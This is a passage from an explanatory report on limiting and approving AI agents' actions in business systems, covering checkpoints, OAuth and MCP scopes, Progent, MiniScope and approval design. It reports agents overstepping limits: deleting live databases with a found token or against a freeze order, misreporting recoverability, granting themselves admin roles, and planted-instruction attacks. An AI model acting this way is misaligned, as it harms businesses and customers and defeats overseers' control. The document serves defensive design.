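People can approve plans carelessly too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them without review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had skipped a section and said that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

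Felder and colleagues built a tool that displays the agent's assumptions and lets developers comment on particular parts of a plan. In a comparison with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers reported more control with the tool and paid more attention to what the software should do, but they also took longer.

A good plan doesn't make every later action safe. A user may rightly approve a step such as "remove unused files" even though the agent is wrong about which files are unused. Agents also depart from plans, as Felder and colleagues note, citing an earlier analysis of 16,991 agent runs.

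### Checks during a task

Checking only at the end is risky when errors build on each other. If each step has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten steps are correct is only 35%. Checking after every step avoids this but takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice as a scheduling problem. For each possible next checkpoint, their model calculates

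expected time = time to check + P(no error) × time for the remaining steps + the sum, over each step m, of P(first error at m) × (time to find, correct and redo the work + time still needed)

The method works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. In one example, the five steps have accuracies of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and checking, inspecting or redoing a step each takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step one, the best schedule is to check after steps two, three and five.

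Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With checks during the task, people finished in 228.9 seconds on average, 13.5% faster than the 264.7 seconds they took when they checked only at the end, and 81% of them preferred checking during the task. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when the error came late.

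The agents made an error in six of each participant's seven tasks, which favours frequent checks. If each step were 99.9% reliable, a ten-step task would succeed 99% of the time, and a check partway through would rarely be worth the interruption.

The model also accounts only for time. It assumes that the user can find an error and have the agent redo the work, which isn't possible when the agent has permanently deleted a file. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. For ordinary file changes, their schedules would work well with staging, which keeps mistakes reversible.

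### Learning from earlier answers

A harness could also learn which actions a particular user wants to review. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. The agent first enforces the user's firm limits, such as never writing to a certain folder. For other actions, a statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change and the user's past approvals and refusals.

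In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 run silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also run, but the agent lists them for the user to inspect afterwards. Only actions below 0.20 produce a prompt. The agent becomes less likely to prompt about a minor file after the user approves five changes to it, and more likely to prompt about a more important file after three refusals.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file operations with invented user histories. A separate model judged that a cautious developer would want to review four of them. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about two. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, and each test ran only once, with no real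 users. Hedwig's decisions also don't yet take into account whether an action is reversible, which is a serious gap because the loss from a mistaken file operation depends largely on whether it can be undone.

There is more evidence on predicting what data people will share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to make decisions about a hypothetical assistant. Their system predicts a person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. When the system acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it could decide only about 26% of requests, so users would still have to answer the rest.

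The test also left out one-time answers, which were more than half of all answers. The system therefore had to predict only "always" and "never", which people probably choose when their preferences are firm.

Correctly predicting whether a user would agree to share data doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that predicts those answers perfectly will share the unneeded data without asking.

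Salerno and colleagues also object that repeated approval may come from fatigue or deadline pressure rather than preference. One practitioner they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding not to read anything. If a harness treats those clicks as evidence of growing trust, it will show even fewer prompts for the actions that the user has stopped checking.

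Refusals are better evidence than approvals, because people who click by reflex usually click "allow". After a few refusals, a harness could reasonably become stricter without asking the user. Before it becomes more permissive, it should show the user the rule it has inferred and ask whether to adopt it, preferably when the user isn't in the middle of something else. Hedwig already lets users inspect and revoke what it has learned, but someone who approves requests without reading them may never look.

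## Limiting an agent's access to business systems

When an agent works on a company's customer database or shared documents, the data is on another computer, so file permissions on the user's disk don't protect it. The service that holds the data decides what to allow by checking the credential sent with each request. The credential is usually a token, a string of characters that the service issued earlier and accepts as proof of permission. Any program that sends a valid token gets the access that goes with it.

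### Whose credential the agent uses

Suppose a sales clerk looks after a company's northern customers and asks an agent to correct the address of customer 218. The company could give the agent access to the customer database in three ways.

The simplest way to limit an agent's access is to let it use the token of the clerk it works for. The agent then can't open anything she couldn't open herself, but it can do everything else she can. The database also logs its actions under her name, so nobody can tell later whether she or the agent deleted a record.

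Another option is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If everyone's agent uses the same account, its rights have to cover the work of every user, and a user may be able to use the agent to get records she isn't allowed to see. The log then records what the agent did but not who asked it to.

The company can also give the agent its own identity and have it act on the clerk's behalf. Each request then identifies the agent and the clerk, so the database can check the rights of both and log both names. This takes the most work to set up, because someone has to register each agent and decide what it may do.

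Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* argues that agents fit neither of the older categories, user sessions and service accounts, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Unpredictable behaviour is a good reason to give an agent few rights, but an ordinary token with a narrow scope would also limit its rights.

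### The overlap of three sets of rights

A sensible rule is that an agent should be able to do only what the user may do, what the company lets this agent do, and what the current task requires:

effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the sets. In the clerk's case, the rule might work out like this:

| Operation | Clerk may do it | Agent's grant covers it | Task needs it | Allowed |
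|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer 218's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change customer 218's address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the address on 218's unpaid invoice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change another northern customer's address | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Delete customer 218's record | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read a southern customer's record | No | Yes | No | No |

With the clerk's token, the agent could perform the first five operations, including the deletion. With a service account that held the agent's grant, it could read the southern customer's record. With its own identity, acting on the clerk's behalf, the agent could not perform the deletion or read that record, but it could still change the wrong northern customer's address, which is ruled out only in the task column.

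The rule also stops the agent from correcting the invoice, even though the task calls for it, so the clerk has to correct it herself or ask for a wider grant. The task column is the hardest to fill in, because a company keeps records of what its staff and its agents may do, but nobody has written down what "correct this address" requires.

### The confused deputy

A program that has more authority than the person it works for can end up using that authority for someone who shouldn't have it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy, who named it in 1988, described a compiler that had permission to write to a folder containing a company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

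*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces the problem to confusing designation with authority. Hardy's user only designated a file, and the compiler supplied the authority to write to it. An agent with a shared service account is in the compiler's position when the clerk asks it to summarise complaints from southern customers. The paper's audit found that the agent frameworks it covered controlled which tools an agent had, but did not by default check whether each call was authorised.

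If the agent acts on the clerk's behalf, the database also checks her rights, which solves this version of the problem. The extra check doesn't help if a customer's email contains planted instructions to send out another northern customer's record. The clerk is allowed to read both customers' records, so both checks succeed, and again only comparing the request with what the task requires would reveal the problem.

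### OAuth scopes

Most online services let other programs connect through OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access without the user's password. The user signs in to the service and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes, and the service issues the program a token. Each scope covers a set of operations and data.

Scopes usually allow more than any one task requires. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gmail's programming interface has 79 operations but only 10 scopes to cover them. A scope also tends to apply to every object of a given type. Permission to send Slack messages, for instance, typically lets a program message anyone in the workspace. The user normally agrees to the scopes when connecting the service, before anyone knows what tasks will follow.

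Some programs also ask for more than their own features need. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the smallest set that would support their advertised tools. Six requested too much:

| Connector | Operations its permissions allowed | Operations the smallest set would allow |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
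| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors offered only tools for reading, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. The model can call only the tools that a connector offers, so the extra permissions may never matter in normal use, but someone who stole the access token could use them. The connectors may have changed since then.

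Services can also limit a token's lifetime. Many access tokens expire quickly, which makes a leaked copy much less useful. Short lifetimes do little to limit an agent's own mistakes, because an agent can do a lot of damage while its token is valid. Long jobs need access for longer than one token lasts. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that agents may keep working long after the user's initial interaction, which makes refresh tokens important. A program exchanges a refresh token for new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again.

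### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Agents often reach business services through MCP servers, and the protocol has its own rules for tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the 28 July version of these rules. An agent gets access to read files in a document store roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The MCP server returns an error that should name the scope required, such as `files:read`.
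2. The user signs in through a browser and agrees to that scope.
3. The harness receives a token for this MCP server and repeats the request.
4. If the agent later tries to change a file, the server returns another error, this time naming `files:write`. The harness then asks for a new token with both scopes, which is called step-up authorisation.

A server must reject tokens meant for a different service, and it must not pass the harness's token on to other services. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that passing tokens along can create a confused deputy, because the next service may treat the request as already checked.

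Starting with few scopes and adding more as needed is close to least privilege, but a fallback rule weakens it. If the server's first error doesn't name a scope, the harness requests every scope on the server's published list. The protocol's designers chose this because a general-purpose harness can't know what each service's scopes are for. The guidance is for developers to publish only a basic set, but if a developer publishes every scope, agents will request them all when the error doesn't name one.

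Access also builds up during a session. Each new token is supposed to include the scopes that the harness requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. By the end of a long session, an agent that is only reading files may still have permission to change them. The guidance even recommends adding related scopes to each request so that users have fewer requests to approve.

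Authorisation is optional in MCP, and its authorisation rules apply only to servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the harness takes its credentials from local settings instead. Whoever created those credentials determines how much access they give.

### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft says is generally available, gives agents their own accounts in a company's directory. A company creates a blueprint for each type of agent and then any number of agent identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials that prove who the agent is, and each agent identity holds permissions.

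Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user. The clerk signs in to an application, which passes her token to the blueprint. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra and receives a second token that identifies the particular agent. The agent then submits both tokens to Entra, which checks that they belong together and issues a token for the customer database.

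An administrator approves permissions in advance on the blueprint, and the agents made from it can inherit them. The clerk can't approve permissions for the individual agent herself. Entra therefore provides a good record of what a type of agent may do, but it doesn't determine which permissions a particular task needs.

Storing the credentials in the blueprint also concentrates the risk. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that someone who obtains a blueprint's credentials may be able to affect every agent created from it. Compass also describes how agents can work without a user, using only their own permissions. Such an agent is much like a service account, so the company has to keep its permissions narrow.

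Two gaps reduce the benefit of giving agents separate identities. According to EntraDiff's *Agent Id*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, sign-in policies aimed at agents don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because Entra treats the user as the subject of the request. Microsoft also says that the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data, don't distinguish agents from other applications. An investigator has to combine them with the sign-in logs to identify requests from agents.

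### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company's founder, Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the data was still missing. Railway, which hosted the database, responded after recovering it, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

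The two accounts agree on the main events. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. It found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume with a single command-line request. The volume belonged to the live system. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

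Crane created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. He argues that Railway's tokens have no real limits and that every one is "effectively root", meaning it has full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (or a single environment within it), and OAuth with specific permissions. Crane's token was for the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

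Both can be right, because they are talking about different limits. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, while Crane wanted to restrict what it could do there. Abdelwahab mentions no way to create a token that could change domains but not delete volumes, apart from OAuth, which Railway designed for other companies' applications. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the loss, but one limited to the live environment might not have. Crane may have needed the second kind to manage the company's domains.

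The accounts also differ on backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it, and that he had to restore a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* also reported the recovery. But for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings.

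Railway already let customers recover volumes for 48 hours after deleting them in its dashboard, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applies to both kinds of deletion. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make token levels clearer.

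Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose the workspaces and projects that an agent can reach. An agent can still use an approved tool on the wrong project, so he overstates the protection when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The server also would not have helped Crane if the old token had still been in its file.

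Nobody gave this agent the token, but it could use any credential it could read on the developer's machine. A separate identity for the agent would not have prevented this while the file containing the token was readable. Companies that want to limit an agent's access therefore also need to remove long-lived tokens from disks, or use a sandbox to keep agents from reading them.

### The Replit database

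In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform for creating and hosting software. According to his posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database. This involved no stray token. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

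Replit's agent could reach the live data as part of its normal work because the application had no separate database for development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically. He also promised easier restoration and a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

Replit's main change keeps an agent that is developing software away from live data, while Railway's gives people time to reverse a deletion. Separating the agent from live data is the stronger protection where possible, but it doesn't work for an agent whose job is to update live customer records. Railway's delay still helps if that agent deletes a whole volume, but it wouldn't help reverse a command that sets every customer's address to the same value, because that command deletes no volume.

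In both cases the agent had been told its limits. Crane's project rules and Cursor's own instructions warned against destructive actions, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze. Neither provider's main fix depends on an agent following such instructions.

### Rules for each task

Researchers have proposed many ways to determine what access a task needs. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and identified three common aims: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Eleven or twelve systems pursued each aim, but none fully achieved all three. Only one considered that someone sharing an agent with other people might be malicious, although many business agents serve more than one person.

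The five commercial agents the researchers examined did worse on these aims but generally made it easier to change permissions later. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for it. In Claude Cowork, they could not revoke an old session's access to a folder from within the app.

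*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule can cover the details of a call as well as the tool. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages to one person and block them to everyone else. "Forbid" rules take priority over "allow" rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice.

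1. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack. The model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. This expands the agent's rights, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posts to that name. This narrows the agent's rights, so Progent applies it automatically.
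4. One of the emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. If these fool the model, it may propose to allow sending email, but that is another expansion and needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set under the proposed rules, Progent accepts the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. A logic solver, a program that checks such statements exactly, compares the two sets of rules, so a manipulated model can't widen the agent's rights without being noticed.

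On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, Progent reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed its legitimate tasks about as often as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so reviewing them should be manageable.

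These tests covered attacks but not an agent's own mistakes. The AgentDojo rules always allowed read-only tools that looked harmless, so Progent did not limit reading to what each task needed. In the PocketOS case, rules for Railway's tools would not have helped, because the agent sent its request from the shell. Progent can cover a harness's built-in tools only if developers build it into the agent.

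### The smallest sufficient set of permissions

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to work with the scopes that services already have. The agent submits a plan of its operations, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers them. It then prompts the user to approve any new ones for one use, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's real tokens away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

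Finding the smallest set is harder than picking the narrowest scope for each operation. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise 24 of the 37 operations. Suppose a plan needs two operations. Scope A covers the first and allows three operations in total, scope B covers the second and allows four others, and scope C covers both and allows five. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation gives A and B, which together allow seven operations. C is the better choice because it allows only five.

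MiniScope treats this as an optimisation problem:

minimise the total cost of the chosen scopes, so that at least one chosen scope covers each operation in the plan

By default, a scope's penalty is the number of operations it allows. The calculation is quick, and MiniScope slowed tasks by only 1–6% in tests with ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The comparison used MiniScope's own answers as the standard, so it couldn't show a model doing better than MiniScope.

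A count of operations is a crude measure of danger because it ignores how much data a scope exposes and gives reading a calendar's settings the same weight as deleting the calendar. Different sets can also be equally small. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their smallest set is the only one. If one set lets an agent read all events and another lets it edit a few, a user may care a great deal which one the software picks.

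A more serious limitation is that MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions sufficient for the agent's plan, which may differ from what the user's task requires. If the agent misunderstands "tidy my inbox" and plans to delete 4,000 emails, that set includes permission to delete emails. The user then has to notice the mistake when asked to approve the permission. Once she approves it, the agent can delete any email, because MiniScope doesn't restrict actions within a scope.

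The prompts could also be frequent. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A language model wrote the requests, so real use might produce more or fewer prompts.

### Predicting what a task needs

Agents often choose tools that give them more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one over 30% of the time. The paper argues that agents should consider privilege while they plan, because a check made only when an action runs does not influence which tool the agent picks.

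Even a careful agent often can't know at the start of a task which permissions it will need. In Progent's example, the user's request doesn't mention Slack, and the agent learns it needs Slack only after reading an email. A system that sets permissions in advance and doesn't let them change will block that task, while one that lets the agent add permissions has to distinguish a real need from one planted by an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that it can be unclear which precise permissions a request calls for, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a broader permission than the user intended.

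*Authorization Architectures* also notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and recommends measuring attacks stopped, actions wrongly blocked, and the burden on users. The last two matter in a business because if an agent that updates customer records stalls on every tenth request, someone will probably give it a token with broad access to get the work done.

Users can supply some of the missing information by stating their limits, which worked well in Yang and colleagues' tests. A clerk can easily write "Correct the address of customer 218 and change nothing else", and this gives a system like Progent a much better basis for its rules than "fix the customer's details".

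## Approving an agent's actions in business systems

When an agent goes wrong in a business system, the harm often falls on customers or colleagues who never agreed to the risk. A clerk who tells an agent to correct one address and change nothing else is limiting that risk. ABC News reported a case of such harm in Australia on 10 August 2026. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. A permission prompt would have gone to the user, who stood to gain from the change.

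Suppose the clerk now gives an agent a larger task: merging the duplicates among her company's 62,000 customer records. The agent proposes to copy any missing details into the records it will keep and then delete 4,000 others. If it has mistaken a father and son with the same name and address for one person, the support team loses the son's complaint and the accounts department can't match his payment to an invoice. The clerk may never notice, because her customer list just looks tidier.

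### Grading actions by consequence

Most of the agent's work on the duplicates needs no approval. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the merge, a company might use these grades:

| Grade | Example | Check |
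|---|---|---|
| Reading | Comparing names, addresses and phone numbers | Access rights and a log |
| Reversible change | Marking a record as a possible duplicate | Runs, up to a limit on the number of records |
| Irreversible change | Permanently deleting a record | A person approves it in advance |
| Effect on outsiders | Emailing customers to confirm their details | A person approves the recipients and the text |

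An action can fall into more than one grade, in which case the stricter check should apply. For example, marking a record as a duplicate is easy to reverse, but if the delivery system skips marked records, a customer doesn't receive their order. Reading data can also cause harm, so Yan labelled the sensitivity of a tool's data and the tool's effect on other people separately from its type of action.

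The grade also depends on the database. If it keeps deleted records for 30 days, a deletion is reversible for that long. Engineers can therefore make some approvals unnecessary by changing the system.

### Labels for destructive tools

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the protocol's tools as "model-controlled", so a harness needs a way to tell which ones can do damage. The server that offers a tool can attach four labels to it. In a March article, the protocol's maintainers explained what a harness should assume when a label is missing (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

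| Label | What it tells the harness | Assumption if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It can make changes |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something or only add to it | They can destroy |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | It isn't safe |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems or people | It does |

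The third label matters if the connection fails halfway through the merge. Repeating a call that deletes a fixed list of records does no further harm, but repeating one that deletes "the next 100 duplicates" removes another 100.

With these labels, a harness can run read-only tools immediately and ask before running destructive ones. But the labels are only hints written by the server's developer, and a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers. A company can rely on the labels more when it runs the server itself.

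Even an accurate label describes a tool rather than a particular call, so a tool for merging records has the same label whether it merges two records or 4,000. The four labels also don't cover whether anyone can reverse a change or whose data it affects. In March, many servers still had no labels, and no harness showed them in its approval prompts. The maintainers advise developers to enforce guarantees through controls that don't depend on the labels.

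### Who should approve the deletion

The clerk can confirm that she wanted the duplicates merged, but the data owner should approve the deletion. The data owner is the person responsible for the customer records as a whole, perhaps the head of customer operations. The owner knows that the accounts department relies on old customer numbers, and she isn't in a hurry to finish the clerk's task.

The six agencies don't go quite this far. They recommend that a company clearly assign responsibility for errors, and that system designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs approval. It makes sense to ask the person who would be responsible for deleting 4,000 records to approve the deletion first.

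This is a form of separation of duties, an old accounting rule that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply the rule to agents by giving them separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". In the merge, one agent with read-only access would look for duplicates, and another program would delete only the records on an approved list.

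The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions together, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement among agents is weaker evidence if they use the same model and data. For example, a second agent that checks the match by comparing names and addresses again will also mistake the father and son for one person.

The agencies also say agents shouldn't be able to extend their own rights. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control. The company's automated reviewer caught the mismatch.

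### The Kiro outage

A case at Amazon shows what can happen without a second approval, although the company disputes the cause. In mid-December 2025, one system at Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter and reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company gave such tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would.

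Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

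The two explanations of the December outage could both be true. Excessive permissions may have allowed the deletion, and Kiro may still have chosen it. Amazon's statement doesn't address what Kiro decided to do.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. A second reviewer can catch human mistakes too, so The Decoder seems unfair in finding this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that user error was the cause. A stronger objection is that the requirement, as Amazon words it, covers access, so a colleague who approves an engineer's access may never see the deletion that follows.

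Amazon's retail business had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported a new approval rule in its headline, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary return to more human and procedural checks. An executive also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, according to internal documents described in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

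Amazon says that only one of the retail incidents involved AI, and that in that incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A person was already deciding whether to act on the agent's advice, but had the wrong information.

### What the request must show

The data owner therefore needs facts from the database as well as the agent's description of its plan. For the merge, the request should include:

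- the number of records, here 4,000 of 62,000, and the rule that the agent used to match them
- the records that other work depends on, such as 310 with unpaid invoices and 45 with open complaints
- a sample of matched pairs, side by side
- what nobody can undo, such as deletions that the database will pass on to a partner company

Nobody will read 4,000 pairs carefully, so the size of the sample matters. Suppose 2% of the matches are wrong, which would affect 80 customers. The chance that a random sample of 100 pairs includes at least one of them is

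1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If only 0.5% of the matches are wrong, which is still 20 customers, the chance of finding at least one error in 100 pairs falls to 39%. Finding none shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of the matches are wrong, which could still be nearly 120 customers.

These figures assume that the data owner can recognise a false match. The father and son look like duplicates unless the request shows their dates of birth. The database should draw the sample, because an agent asked to pick examples might choose its clearest matches. A random sample is also a poor way to find the most damaging errors, so someone in accounts should check the 310 records with unpaid invoices separately, or the agent should leave them out.

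### Approval for exact records

If the system stores the data owner's answer as "the agent may delete duplicates", it has the same flaw as a broad "don't ask again" rule. She examined one list, but the agent could use her approval for another. A safer procedure would work like this:

1. The database saves the list of records, the current version of each and the operation that the agent wants to perform. It also calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the list changes.
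2. The data owner approves that list. The system stores the fingerprint with her name and an expiry time, such as the end of the next working day.
3. When the agent submits the merge, the database recalculates the fingerprint from the submitted list. It refuses the request if the fingerprints differ, the approval has expired or the agent has already used it.
4. The database skips any record that has changed since the approval and reports it.

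The last step protects a customer who placed an order overnight under the supposed duplicate, since the order suggests that the record is in use. If the agent finds 20 more duplicates the next day, it has to ask for approval again, but the new request only has to show those 20.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an outdated "allow" decision. They recommend checking authorisation for every request, signing authorised commands cryptographically and setting an expiry time whenever one agent delegates rights to another.

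### Limits on totals and speed

Suppose the company requires approval only for deletions of more than 100 records. An agent that runs into this limit may split the job into 40 batches of 100. Each batch is permitted, but together they delete everything that the data owner was supposed to review. The limit should therefore apply to the running total:

D + n ≤ L

Here n is the number of records in the new request, D is the number already deleted for the task, and L is the most the agent may delete without approval. D has to include deletions by every agent working on the task. A daily limit isn't enough, because 100 deletions a day still add up to 4,000 in 40 days. Refunds add up in the same way, since 200 permitted refunds of $50 cost $10,000.

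A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. At 100 deletions an hour, the merge takes 40 hours, and someone who spots the problem after three hours can stop it with about 300 records gone. The agencies recommend rate limits for interrupting long tasks and disrupting attacks. Rate limits don't stop a single command from deleting a whole database, like the one that deleted the PocketOS volume.

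At Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. A fixed limit on the number of pods the agent could act on would have blocked the first action even if the reviewer had misjudged it.

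### Trial runs and recovery

A trial run calculates what the merge would change without changing anything. The company can then merge 50 real records and wait for the next round of invoices before continuing. The wait is worthwhile because a trial run on a copy of the database won't reveal problems in connected systems, such as an accounting program that still uses the old customer numbers.

Delayed deletion hides records immediately but erases them later. Railway waits 48 hours before erasing its storage volumes, which is long enough to notice a loss that takes a customer's service offline. It would be too short for a wrong merge that first shows up on a monthly invoice. A company could keep hidden records for two or three months, but erase them sooner for customers who have requested it.

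Restoring a deleted record doesn't fully undo a merge, because the surviving record still contains a mixture of two people's details. The database also has to keep the earlier version of each surviving record and note where each detail came from.

Backups need a separate credential so that a token that can delete customer records can't also delete the backups. Restoring a backup to a separate location and retrieving the lost records from it is usually better than overwriting the live data, which would erase newer orders.

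A log should record who requested the merge, who approved it and which records it changed. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. In one of their hypothetical examples, an insider tells an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. The agencies admit that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. A list of changed customer records should be much easier to search than a transcript of the agent's reasoning.

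### What administrators can enforce

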